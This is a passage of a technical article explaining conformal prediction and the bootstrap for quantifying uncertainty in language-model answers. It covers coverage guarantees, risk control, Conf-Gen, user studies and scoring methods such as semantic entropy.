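# Conformal inference and bootstrapping for quantifying uncertainty in language-model outputs

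## What conformal prediction and the bootstrap each do

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that replaces a model's single best guess with a set of candidate answers and guarantees how often such sets contain the right one. The user chooses an error level, alpha (α). With alpha at 0.1, the sets contain the right answer at least 90% of the time, a probability statisticians call the coverage. The bootstrap resamples existing data to estimate how much a statistic, such as a model's average test score, would vary if someone collected new data. Researchers now apply both methods to large language models, which write text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) after another. These models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so fluency is of little help in judging whether to rely on an answer.

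Both methods are older than today's language models. Efron (1979), in *Bootstrap Methods*, introduced the bootstrap as a general tool and tried it on problems such as the variance of a sample median and the error rate of a linear classifier. Efron and Gong (1983) later described a theme of this work as the "substitution of raw computing power for theoretical analysis". Conformal prediction began with Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik (1998), in *Learning by Transduction*, who wanted to attach a measure of confidence to each prediction of a support-vector machine, a type of classifier. They tested their scheme on handwritten 2s and 7s from US postal data. Their own prediction algorithm made five mistakes on 100 test digits where the standard machine made one, so they kept the standard machine's predictions and attached their confidence measure to those. Most later work likewise takes predictions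 from whatever model does best and uses the conformal step to supply the error rate. Papadopoulos and colleagues published the "split" version, which needs less computation, in 2002, and Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer wrote the first book on conformal prediction, *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*, in 2005. Wider interest came late. Campos, Farinhas and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing*, counted 16 computer-science preprints containing the phrase "conformal prediction" in 2018 and 224 in 2023.

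### Why a model's own confidence carries no guarantee

A language model already produces numbers that look like measures of uncertainty. At every step it assigns a probability to each possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, one can read off the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D", and for a longer answer, one can multiply the probabilities of its tokens. One can also ask the model how sure it is and get an answer like "80%". *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds a third kind of signal, behaviour such as hedging or refusing, and warns against substituting one kind for another. A model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse, and most users see only the text.

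A language model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Nothing in how language models are built enforces this. Pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict text, generally leaves its next-token probabilities well calibrated. The later stages that turn it into an assistant then make calibration worse, according to the review of earlier work in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026). One suspected cause is the reward model, which grades responses during this later training, because reward models often give higher scores to confident responses whether or not they are correct.

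*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that models' stated confidence clusters near the top of the range however well they are doing. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) finds that small instruction-tuned models (3 to 9 billion parameters), when simply asked for a percentage, report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

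The size of the error also depends on the setting. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) compares the two signals in seven models on AfriMMLU, a multiple-choice test in African languages and English. In the African languages, the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probability. In English, the two signals were about equally well calibrated. Earlier comparisons disagree about which signal is better in general. One reason, according to *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), is that the result can depend on how the comparison is measured, even when the answers are the same.

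Badly calibrated confidence scores can still be useful. If a model gives 0.95 to its good answers and 0.85 to its bad ones, the scores separate good from bad perfectly, and a user can correct the scale by checking the scores against questions with known answers.

### Split conformal prediction on a multiple-choice question

Split conformal prediction does that checking. It needs a trained model, a calibration set (examples with known answers that the model did not train on) and a nonconformity score, which is larger the worse an answer fits the model's prediction. For multiple-choice questions, a natural score is 1 minus the probability the model gives an option. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) teach the method with this score in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*. Suppose there are 19 calibration questions and alpha is 0.1.

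1. For each calibration question, look up the probability that the model gave to the correct option, and subtract it from 1. This yields 19 scores.
2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
3. Multiply 1 minus alpha by the number of calibration questions plus one, and round up. That is 0.9 × 20 = 18, so the 18th smallest score becomes the threshold.
4. For a new question, score every option in the same way and keep each option whose score is at or below the threshold. The options that remain form the prediction set.

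Suppose, as an invented example, that the sorted scores are 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.19, 0.22, 0.27, 0.31, 0.38, 0.44, 0.52, 0.61, 0.70, 0.82 and 0.95. The 18th is 0.82, so the rule is to keep every option with a probability of at least 0.18. If the model gives a new question's four options probabilities of 0.55, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05, the set holds the first two. If it puts 0.93 on one option, the set holds only that option. If the probabilities are nearly equal, at 0.28, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.22, the set holds all four. The size of the set therefore indicates how uncertain the model is.

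The "plus one" in step 3 matters when there are few calibration questions. With ten questions instead of 19, a threshold at the ninth smallest score would cover nine of the ten calibration questions, exactly 90%, but it would cover a new question only 9 times in 11, or about 82%. The formula gives 0.9 × 11 = 9.9, which rounds up to the tenth score and raises coverage to 10 in 11. With eight questions, the formula gives the ninth smallest score, which doesn't exist. By convention the threshold is then infinite and the set contains every option. At alpha 0.1, a finite threshold therefore requires at least nine calibration questions.

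*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) proves that this rule is equivalent to choosing the smallest threshold whose miss rate on the calibration set is at most α − (1 − α)/n, where n is the number of calibration questions. With α = 0.1 and n = 19, this limit is 1/19, so the threshold may miss at most one calibration question. Tuning the threshold to miss 10% of the calibration questions would be slightly too lenient, because the calibration miss rate is only a noisy estimate of the true one.

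### Why the coverage holds

The proof uses only ranks. The new question is the 20th, and S₂₀ is the score of its correct option. We don't know S₂₀ when the model answers because we don't know which option is correct. But the prediction set contains the correct option exactly when S₂₀ is at or below the threshold, which is the 18th smallest of the other 19 scores, so we only need to find how often that happens.

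We can sort all 20 scores into one list, supposing for now that no two are equal. If S₂₀ is below the threshold, at most 17 other scores are below it, so its rank is 18 or lower. If S₂₀ is above the threshold, at least 18 scores are below it, so its rank is 19 or 20. The set therefore contains the correct option exactly when S₂₀ has a rank from 1 to 18. The argument assumes only that the 20 questions were equally likely to arrive in any order, which gives S₂₀ a probability of 1/20 of having each rank. The probability that the set contains the correct option is therefore 18/20, or 0.9.

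The same argument works for any n and alpha, and *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) sets it out in a few lines. Let k be the position of the threshold in the sorted list of calibration scores, which is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up. With no ties,

$$P(\text{the set contains the correct answer}) = \frac{k}{n+1}.$$

Because k is rounded up, this is at least 1 − α and exceeds it by less than 1/(n + 1).

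Ties between scores can only push the coverage up, so the lower bound survives them.

This assumption is called exchangeability. Data are exchangeable when their joint distribution is the same in any order. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but exchangeable data need not be independent. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are exchangeable even though each card changes the odds for the next. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the example of two coins that are each fair but land on different sides three-quarters of the time. The coins depend on each other, but their joint distribution is the same whichever comes first.

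In language-model calibration, whether exchangeability holds depends mostly on where the calibration questions come from. Calibrating on a random part of a benchmark satisfies the condition for the rest of that benchmark. The condition fails if the model is calibrated on school exams and then deployed on patients' questions. Questions that the model saw in training are also unsuitable for calibration, because the model will tend to score too well on them and the threshold will be too low.

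A user can accidentally break the guarantee by comparing two models on the calibration set, keeping the one with the lower error and then calibrating it on the same data. Angelopoulos and colleagues set this case as an exercise. The calibration questions influenced the choice of model and the new question did not, so the 20 scores are no longer exchangeable. Choosing a prompt or a scoring rule on the calibration set causes the same problem, so any tuning needs separate data.

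The coverage guarantee requires exchangeability but doesn't depend on the quality of the model, which makes the method attractive but also easy to misread. A hopeless model gets the same 90% coverage as an excellent one, but its sets are larger. Angelopoulos and Bates consider the extreme case in which the scores are random noise. The sets then contain a random sample of the options, just large enough to reach the required coverage, and are useless. How useful the sets are therefore depends on the score.

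An older version, full conformal prediction, needs no separate calibration set. It refits the model once for every candidate answer to every new question, with that candidate added to the training data. This takes too much computation for a large language model, so "conformal prediction" in work on language models nearly always means the split version.

### From four options to free text

Step 4 of the procedure goes through every option. This is easy with four options but impossible with free text, where the candidates are all the strings a model could write. Numerical answers can also have infinitely many candidates, but the set is usually an interval, so we only have to compute its two ends. Sentences can't be ordered like numbers, so in practice the candidates have to come from the model itself, for instance by sampling a few dozen responses. If none of these responses is right, the set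 will not contain a right answer, whatever the threshold.

The score is also harder to interpret for free text. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are the same answer, but the model divides its probability among them, and each extra token multiplies the probability by another factor below one. A low probability may therefore reflect long or unusual wording rather than doubt about the facts. Correctness is harder to judge too. A program can check whether the letter "B" matches the answer key, but a person or another model has to compare a paragraph with a reference answer (one known to be correct), and the paragraph may be right in its first sentence and wrong in its third.

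Campos and colleagues also object that exchangeability is incompatible with the way most systems generate language, since each token depends on the ones before it. This is a serious problem for token-by-token guarantees. It mostly goes away if each data point is a whole question together with its answer, because questions can be exchangeable even when the words inside an answer are not. Several responses sampled for one question form a batch and do not count as separate data points.

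### Marginal, group-conditional and per-query coverage

The 90% in the proof is an average, and it matters what the average is taken over. X is the query, Y is the correct answer, and C(X) is the prediction set.

Marginal coverage is what split conformal prediction delivers:

$$P\big(Y \in C(X)\big) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

The probability averages over both the queries that might come next and the calibration sets that the user might have drawn. Any one calibration set gives a threshold that is somewhat too strict or too lenient, so its true coverage differs from 90%. For independent draws without ties, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that this coverage follows a Beta distribution exactly. With 19 calibration questions and alpha at 0.1, its standard deviation is about 6.5 percentage points, and the chance that true coverage is below 80% is roughly 8%. With 1,000 questions the coverage is typically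 between 88% and 92%, which is why Angelopoulos and Bates suggest a calibration set of about that size.

Group-conditional coverage requires the same rate within every group g that the user has named in advance, such as each language or each subject:

$$P\big(Y \in C(X) \mid X \text{ belongs to } g\big) \ge 1-\alpha \quad \text{for every } g.$$

Marginal coverage does not guarantee coverage within each group. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population in which 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B. Sets that always contain the right answer for A and never for B have 90% marginal coverage. Running the procedure separately in each group, with a separate threshold for each, fixes this, but every group then needs enough calibration questions of its own.

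Per-query coverage is stronger again. It requires the rate to hold for each individual query x:

$$P\big(Y \in C(X) \mid X = x\big) \ge 1-\alpha \quad \text{for every } x.$$

Most people take "90% sure" to mean per-query coverage, but no method can guarantee that for every possible data distribution and still be informative. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove this for inputs that vary continuously, so that no exact input has a positive probability of occurring. A method with such a guarantee would have to include each candidate answer, however absurd, with probability at least 1 − α. This is because the calibration set contains no copy of the query, so the data can't rule out that the query is an exception. Text isn't continuous, but long queries repeat so rarely that much the same limit applies in practice.

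### The bootstrap, and how it differs

The bootstrap instead estimates how much a statistic, such as a mean score, would vary from one sample to another. Suppose we want to know the model's average score over all questions of some kind, and the 19 scores above are our only data. Their mean is 0.317, but another 19 questions would have given a different mean. We could measure this variation by drawing thousands of new sets of questions, but that is rarely practical. Efron proposed treating the sample as if it were the population and drawing from that.

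1. Draw 19 scores at random from the 19 in hand, putting each one back before the next draw. Some scores will turn up twice or more, and others will not turn up at all.
2. Compute the statistic, in this case the mean, on the resampled scores.
3. Repeat both steps many times, say 10,000, and keep every result.
4. Sort the 10,000 means. For a 90% interval, take the 5th and the 95th percentiles as its two ends.

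For these 19 scores, the interval runs from roughly 0.22 to 0.42. Putting each score back is essential because otherwise every resample would contain the same 19 numbers and have the same mean. For the mean, a textbook formula gives nearly the same interval. The bootstrap is more useful for statistics with no convenient formula, such as a median or a ratio of two averages, because only the computation in step 2 changes.

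The bootstrap assumes that resamples vary around the sample in about the way that samples vary around the population. This approximation is good for well-behaved statistics and plenty of data, but it is never exact. It requires what statisticians call regularity conditions, and with as few as 19 items the interval can easily be too narrow.

From the same 19 scores, the conformal procedure gave a 90% threshold of 0.82, while the 90% bootstrap interval ends at 0.42. They differ because the threshold concerns the next score and the interval concerns the average score, and individual scores vary far more than their average. Using the upper end of the bootstrap interval as a cut-off for prediction sets would exclude the correct option on six of the 19 calibration questions. It is just as wrong, and perhaps more tempting, to read a conformal set as evidence of how good the model is on average.

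The two methods also respond differently to more data. With 1,900 questions instead of 19, the bootstrap interval would be about ten times narrower, and with enough questions it would shrink almost to a point, because an average can be estimated to any precision given enough data. The conformal threshold would settle near the 90th percentile of the model's scores. The size of the prediction sets would then reflect the model's uncertainty about individual questions, and only a better model or a better scoring function would make them smaller.

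## Choosing what the guarantee should say

The same calibration data can support several different guarantees about a language model's output. They are easy to confuse, because each comes with a figure such as 90%. Six of them are:

| Guarantee | Event | What the probability averages over | Labels needed | What the user receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical response | A new response is no more unusual than the threshold allows | Queries and the responses sampled for them | None | One response, or a warning that it is unusual |
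| Correct answer in the set | At least one candidate in the set is correct | Queries and sampled candidates | A verdict on each candidate for the calibration queries | Several candidates to choose from |
| No false claim | Every claim left in the answer is correct | Queries and generated answers | A verdict on each claim in the calibration answers | One answer, often shortened and sometimes empty |
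| Reliable releases | No single event: the share of wrong answers among those released is at most alpha on average | Whole groups of new queries | A verdict on each calibration answer | Answers to some queries, nothing for the rest |
| Bounded loss | No single event: the loss is at most alpha on average | Queries and outputs | A loss for each calibration query at each threshold | A set, a list or a filtered answer, depending on the loss |
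| Average score | The interval contains the model's true average score | Repeated samples of test queries | A score for each test query | Two numbers about the model, none about any one answer |

In the first five rows, the average also runs over the calibration sets that the user might have drawn.

### A hundred questions to a help desk

Suppose an insurer's help desk puts 100 customer questions to a language model, samples ten responses to each and wants 90% on every row. On 70 questions, all ten responses are right. On 20 questions, all ten repeat a rule that the insurer has since changed, so they agree but are wrong. On the last ten questions, the responses disagree, and only one of the ten responses to each question is right. The help desk shows customers the first response, which happens to be wrong on all of these last ten questions.

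The first response resembles the other nine on 90 questions, which meets the typical-response target, but 20 of those 90 responses are wrong. Calibration can provide this guarantee for any model, however poor, because it only compares the model's responses with each other. A filter for typical responses can even remove correct ones. If one response in ten had given the new rule, the filter would have removed it as unusual, even though it was the only correct response.

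Showing customers all ten responses would include a correct answer on 80 questions. A count like this varies by about three questions either way by chance, so 80 is well short of 90. No threshold can reach 90, because none of the ten responses was correct on the other 20 questions.

A strict filter on individual claims could still succeed. Suppose it leaves the 70 good answers alone, deletes everything from 25 of the bad ones and lets a false claim through in the other five. Then 95 answers contain no false claim, but 25 of them contain no claims. The help desk could instead release only the 50 answers with the best scores and pass the other questions to its staff. If 46 of the 50 are right, 92% of the released answers are correct. However, the staff have to deal with 24 questions that the model had answered correctly.

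Whether the average loss stays below 0.1 depends on how severe the errors are. Suppose the help desk rates the severity of each of the 30 wrong answers from 0 to 1, and the ten scattered errors rate 0.5 each. If the 20 errors from the outdated rule are minor and rate 0.2 each, the average loss over all 100 questions is 0.09. If they make customers miss a deadline and rate 0.8 each, the average is 0.21. Finally, 70 right answers out of 100 give a 90% interval of roughly 62% to 78% for the model's long-run accuracy. That interval may well contain the true figure, but it doesn't tell a customer whether to trust the answer on the screen.

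### Conformal risk control

Split conformal prediction, as described so far, counts each question as a hit or a miss. That is too crude when some errors matter more than others, or when an output can be partly right. For example, if a customer asks which documents a claim requires, a list with four of the five is better than a list with one. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) replaces the miss rate with the average of a loss that the user chooses.

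Let λ be the threshold, with larger values being looser, so that more candidates get in. Let Lᵢ(λ) be the loss on calibration question i at that threshold, for example the share of required documents missing from the list. The method needs exchangeable questions and a loss with four properties:

- It lies between 0 and 1. (Any other upper limit B works if B replaces the 1 in the rule below.)
- It never rises as λ grows. Adding documents to a list can't increase the share that is missing.
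- Where it jumps down, the lower value already applies at the jump itself. Mathematicians call this right-continuity.
- At the loosest setting it is at most α on every question.

The user then picks the smallest λ that satisfies

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\bar L_n(\lambda)+\frac{1}{n+1}\le \alpha,$$

where L̄ₙ(λ) is the average loss on the n calibration questions. If no λ satisfies the rule, the user takes the loosest setting. With 19 calibration questions and α = 0.1, the average loss may be at most 1/19, so the losses on all 19 questions may add up to at most 1. That could be one complete failure or ten losses of 0.1 each. With 999 questions, the average may be as high as 0.099.

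The chosen threshold, λ̂, has an expected loss of at most α on a new question. To prove this, suppose we could also see the new question's losses.

1. Let λ′ be the smallest setting at which the average loss over all n + 1 questions is at most α. There is one, because every loss is at most α at the loosest setting.
2. The rule doesn't know the new question's loss and puts the worst value, 1, in its place. The left-hand side is therefore never smaller than the true average over all n + 1 questions. Any setting that passes the rule also keeps the true average at or below α, so λ̂ is at least as loose as λ′. This is also true if nothing passes, because λ̂ is then the loosest setting.
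3. Losses never rise as the threshold loosens, so the new question's loss at λ̂ is no larger than its loss at λ′.
4. The value of λ′ depends on the n + 1 questions but not on their order. By exchangeability, the new question is equally likely to be any one of them, so its expected loss at λ′ is the expected average over all of them. That is at most α.

In symbols,

$$E[L_{n+1}(\hat\lambda)]\le E[L_{n+1}(\lambda')]=E[\bar L_{n+1}(\lambda')]\le\alpha .$$

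Split conformal prediction is a special case of this rule, because the two give the same threshold when the loss is 1 if the set misses the correct answer and 0 otherwise. For independent, non-negative losses with no jump at any threshold fixed in advance, the expected loss is also at least α − 2/(n + 1), so with large n the method is only slightly more conservative than α requires.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images of gut polyps, where the loss was the share of polyp pixels that the output missed. With α = 0.1 and 1,000 calibration images, they found a mean loss of 0.0987 and a standard deviation of 0.0114 over 1,000 random splits of the data. The mean agrees with the theory, but the loss, like coverage, varies with the calibration set, and the loss on many individual splits will have exceeded 0.1. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory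 in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that a guarantee valid for any number of calibration examples may encourage inexperienced clinicians to use too few. Other methods bound the loss with high probability over the choice of calibration set. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that guarantees on the expected loss are typically tighter, so the extra assurance of a high-probability bound usually makes the output less useful.

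The average loss can also be low when a few losses are large. A loss of 0.1 on every question has the same mean as a loss of 1 on every tenth question and 0 on the rest. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) extends the method to the average loss among the worst cases.

The condition that fails most often is that the loss never rises as the threshold loosens. For instance, the share of wrong answers among those released can go up or down as a filter lets more through. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this condition, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever α the user chose. One repair is to replace the loss at each threshold with the worst loss at that threshold or any looser one. This restores the guarantee, but if the loss often rises, the result is too cautious to be of much use. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) splits the proof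 into two steps. A loss that never rises makes the choice of threshold stable, and stability is enough to control the risk, so other ways of achieving stability would also work.

### Conf-Gen

Angelopoulos and colleagues had in mind a model that sorts inputs into known categories. *Conf-Gen* (Loaiza-Ganem, Zhang and colleagues, ICML 2026) adapts their method to models that generate their own candidates. A selection function takes the query and a sequence of generated outputs and returns some of them, selecting more cautiously as λ grows. An admissibility function then scores the returned outputs, and higher scores are better. The calibration data consist of the admissibility for each calibration query at every λ. The user sets a target γ, which corresponds to 1 − α, and picks the smallest λ at which average admissibility on the calibration data reaches γ(n + 1)/n. The expected admissibility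 for a new query is then at least γ.

Two rows of the table follow from different choices of these parts. If the selection function adds candidates as λ grows, and admissibility is 1 when at least one candidate in the set is correct, the result is a set that contains a correct answer. If the function instead deletes claims as λ grows, and admissibility is 1 when all the remaining claims are correct, the result is an answer with no false claims.

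Conf-Gen weakens several of the earlier requirements. The output can be a sequence or a single answer as well as a set. People can rate the admissibility of the calibration outputs by hand, so neither a reference answer nor a program that computes admissibility is needed. Conf-Gen also replaces right-continuity with a milder condition, which also holds when there are only finitely many thresholds to choose from.

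Conf-Gen's most important change is to relax conformal risk control's requirement that the loss never rise as λ grows. Suppose a system asks a weak model first, then stronger ones, and returns the first answer whose score clears λ. Raising λ usually gives a better answer, but occasionally a stronger model gets a question wrong that a weaker one got right. Conformal risk control rules this system out because the loss rises on those few questions. Conf-Gen requires only that expected admissibility never fall as λ grows, given the values of λ̂ and λ′. A rising overall average would not be enough, because λ′ depends partly on the new query. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues acknowledge that this condition is harder to verify formally. In cases like the cascade of models, the guarantee therefore rests on a plausible argument about how the models behave, rather than on a property that anyone could check,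 as in the original method.

The guarantee still requires exchangeability, and the most cautious setting must still meet the target on every query. The help desk could not satisfy the second requirement, because all ten responses were wrong on 20 questions. Conf-Gen lets the system abstain and counts abstaining as meeting the target. The theorem then applies, but users should check how often the system abstains before relying on the figure.

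The experiments show this limit. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues sampled 20 answers per question from LLaMA-13B, a 2023 model. For most targets up to 0.84, their method returned fewer answers than an earlier conformal method. From 0.85 upwards, the threshold became infinite and the system returned every answer it had. In another test, an agent carried out web tasks such as finding a hotel, and a language model judged whether it had succeeded. A single attempt succeeded about 60% of the time. The calibrated system guaranteed at least one successful attempt more than 65% of the time with fewer than two attempts on average, and nearly 80% of the time with more, but someone still has to work out which attempt succeeded.

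One of their experiments, on random forests (classifiers in which many decision trees vote), shows that the mathematics can also limit which guarantees a user can choose. The method cannot provide the natural guarantee, that the final vote is correct, because adding trees can turn a correct vote into a wrong one, and this happens often enough that even the weaker condition fails. They instead guaranteed that at least 30 of the selected trees are right, which is a majority whenever the system selects 59 trees or fewer.

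### Who has to use the output

A set that contains one correct answer is useful to someone who can recognise that answer. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) models this with two simulated users, an expert and a guesser. The expert always spots the correct label if it is in the set, so the expert's accuracy equals the coverage, whatever the size of the set. The guesser picks from the set at random and does worse with every extra candidate. A program that runs candidate code against a complete set of tests is close to the expert, while a customer of the help desk who is given ten conflicting accounts of an insurance policy is closer to the guesser.

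In experiments, people fall somewhere in between. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with three tasks: recognising objects in photographs, naming the emotion in Reddit comments and classifying names in sentences. Each participant got either no help, the model's top three labels or a conformal set with the same coverage as the top three. Each combination of task and help had 50 participants, and follow-up tests brought the total to 600. People were more accurate with conformal sets than with the top three labels on all three tasks, but not consistently faster. On the emotion task, they scored 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with the top three. The model's first guess was right 67.2% of the time on that task, and the model alone was also more accurate than people with sets on the names task. The sets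 helped most when they contained a single label.

Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, found more mixed results. They asked 600 people to label images from a list of 1,000 categories. On easy images, conformal sets did no better than the model's top one or top ten labels, and sometimes worse. Sets were more useful on hard images that the researchers had blurred or covered with artificial snow and frost. Where the sets were relatively small (about 30 labels), people labeled 45% of images correctly with them, 36% with the top ten and 24% unaided. Where the sets averaged about 90 labels, people did just as well unaided. The top-one and top-ten displays also showed the model's confidence, which the sets did not, so the study did not isolate the effect of the sets themselves. When people using a set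 mislabeled an undistorted image, the correct label was in the set 60% of the time.

These results complicate the advice to equalise coverage across groups. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) ran further randomised trials for *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*. They found that prediction sets improved people's accuracy more on some groups in the data than on others, and that equalising coverage widened the gap. This is probably because raising coverage for a group on which the model is less accurate requires larger sets, and people do worse with larger sets. The researchers recommend equalising set size instead.

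*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) raises a more basic doubt about using prediction sets to make decisions. A doctor who knows that a condition has a 30% probability can weigh the drawbacks of a test against the harm of missing the disease. A set of three conditions doesn't show which is most likely, so there is no single right way to use it to get the best result on average. Someone who wants to limit the worst case should choose the action whose worst outcome across the set is least bad. That rule may suit some medical decisions, but it is a poor one for most everyday decisions.

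Hullman and colleagues also note that some researchers mistake marginal coverage for per-query coverage, even in published applied work. An expert often has information the model lacks, such as how the patient looked in the consulting room, and the coverage doesn't account for it. Hullman and colleagues suggest that designers might reverse the usual order by first fixing what the user needs, such as a set small enough to read, and then getting as much coverage as possible within that limit.

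All of these experiments used short labels from a fixed list. Comparing ten paragraphs takes far longer than comparing ten labels, and a reader who has asked a model for information usually can't tell which paragraph is right. For that reader, one answer without false claims, or a refusal to answer, is probably more useful than a set with higher coverage. Sets of free-text answers make more sense where a specialist or a program checks them before anyone acts on them.

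## Scoring responses by how unusual or doubtful they are

The coverage guarantee holds for any score (*Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, 2025), but the choice of score determines how many wrong candidates the set includes.

Only the order of the scores matters. Doubling every score also doubles the threshold and leaves the sets unchanged. For the sets to be small, a right answer has to score lower than the wrong answers to the same question. Right answers to different questions also need similar scores, because all the questions share one threshold. If right answers to hard questions score 0.8 and wrong answers to easy questions score 0.5, any threshold high enough to include the right answers to the hard questions also includes the wrong answers to the easy ones.

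The main scores differ in the access they require and in what they apply to:

| Score | What the user needs | What gets a score |
|---|---|---|
| Token likelihood | One response and its token probabilities | Each response |
| Frequency among samples | Repeated responses and a way to group equivalent ones | Each group of equivalent responses |
| Semantic entropy | The same; token probabilities are optional | The question as a whole |
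| Embedding similarity | Repeated responses and an embedding model | Each response |
| Judge's rating | One response and a model to rate it | Each response |

Some scores instead use the model's internal layers, as in *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026), which requires access to the model itself.

### Token likelihood

The usual score is the negative of the average log-probability of the response's tokens:

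$$s(y)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(y_i\mid y_{<i},x),$$

where x is the query, yᵢ is the i-th of the response's N tokens and y₍<ᵢ₎ stands for the tokens before it. The division by N corrects for length. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a three-token answer has a probability of 0.73 and a 12-token answer 0.28, but their average scores are the same. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, note that this correction has had some success in practice but has little theoretical justification.

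Token likelihood takes little compute to obtain, but it can rank wrong answers above correct ones. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested Qwen3-8B, a model that can answer with or without first writing out its reasoning. A higher answer probability predicted a correct answer when reasoning was off but a wrong one when it was on, although the model's weights were identical. Recalibrating would restore coverage but leave the ranking unchanged. The threshold would have to rise until the prediction sets included the less likely correct answers, and they would include the more likely wrong answers first.

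### Frequency among repeated samples

A user who can't see token probabilities can ask the same question many times and count the answers. After grouping equivalent answers, let pₖ be the share of responses in group k. The simplest score is 1 − pₖ. Azizi (2026), in *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, instead sorts the groups from largest to smallest and adds up the shares of all the groups ahead of k:

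$$s_k=\sum_{j<k}p_j .$$

Suppose 20 responses fall into groups of 12, 5 and 3. The simple scores are 0.40, 0.75 and 0.85, and the cumulative scores are 0, 0.60 and 0.85. The largest group always has a cumulative score of 0, so the set is never empty, whereas the simple score can produce an empty set. For example, if the threshold is 0.6 and the 20 responses form five groups of four, every group has a simple score of 0.8 and the user gets no answers, even though alternatives would be most useful for this kind of question.

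Both scores depend on how the responses are grouped. Azizi takes the first ungrouped response, groups it with every other ungrouped response whose embedding is close enough to it, and repeats this until none are left, so the result can depend on the order of the responses. Farquhar and colleagues group two answers together if a language model judges that each implies the other in the context of the question. This method can still separate answers over differences that don't matter. For example, when asked when a television service was launched, a model answered "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others. These were put in separate groups, which made the model look uncertain.

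### Semantic entropy

Entropy measures how widely a distribution is spread. Farquhar and colleagues compute it over groups of equivalent answers, so that different wordings of one answer do not count as disagreement:

$$SE(x)=-\sum_{c}P(c\mid x)\log P(c\mid x).$$

P(c | x) is the probability that an answer to x belongs to group c. The main version estimates it from token probabilities. A "discrete" version uses each group's share of the responses instead and performed about as well.

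In an example from *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026), a model with 0.5 billion parameters answered "D" to a multiple-choice question whose correct answer was B. The entropy of its token probabilities was 0.000 bits, which suggests complete certainty. But five samples gave D, A, B, D and C, and the semantic entropy calculated from the frequency of each answer was 1.92 bits, close to the maximum of 2 bits for four options. Samples would hardly vary this much if the model put almost all its probability on "D", so they presumably came from more random sampling settings. Entropy figures are therefore comparable only when the settings are the same.

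Farquhar and colleagues compared scores by their AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An uninformative score has an AUROC of 0.5. Across 30 combinations of tasks and models from 2023, semantic entropy averaged 0.790, while entropy without the grouping averaged 0.691.

However, all responses to a question share one entropy value, so entropy can't help choose between them. It is better suited to deciding whether to answer at all, or whether a question needs a larger set.

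### A judge's rating

A judge is a model that rates responses, possibly including its own. In the P(True) method, a model sees several of its own answers and then judges whether one of them is true. The score is 1 minus the probability it assigns to "true". P(True) had an average AUROC of 0.698 in the comparison by Farquhar and colleagues, but it seemed to improve with model size.

If the judge's token probabilities are not available, the user can ask the judge for a rating in words or numbers. These ratings tend to take few distinct values because models' stated confidence clusters near the top of the scale. If a judge gives 9 out of 10 to most responses, the threshold has to accept all of those responses or none. Accepting them all preserves coverage but makes the sets larger. Averaging several ratings can break some of these ties.

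### The Gram-matrix score

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content as a direction in space. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Pang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Conformal Inference*, use these cosines to measure how unusual each of n responses is:

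1. Embed every response as a vector of length 1.
2. Compute the cosine between every pair of responses, including each response with itself. The table of these cosines is the Gram matrix.
3. For each response, square its n cosines, add them up and take the square root.
4. Divide the result by √n and subtract it from 1.

In symbols, with θᵢⱼ the angle between responses i and j,

$$e_i=\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\cos^2\theta_{ij}},\qquad \Phi_i=1-\frac{e_i}{\sqrt n}.$$

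Suppose four of five responses have a cosine of 0.9 with each other, and the fifth has a cosine of 0.1 with each of them. For each of the four, the squared cosines add up to 1 + 3 × 0.81 + 0.01 = 3.44. The square root is 1.85, and dividing by √5 gives 0.83, so the score is about 0.17. For the fifth response, the sum is 1 + 4 × 0.01 = 1.04 and the score is about 0.54.

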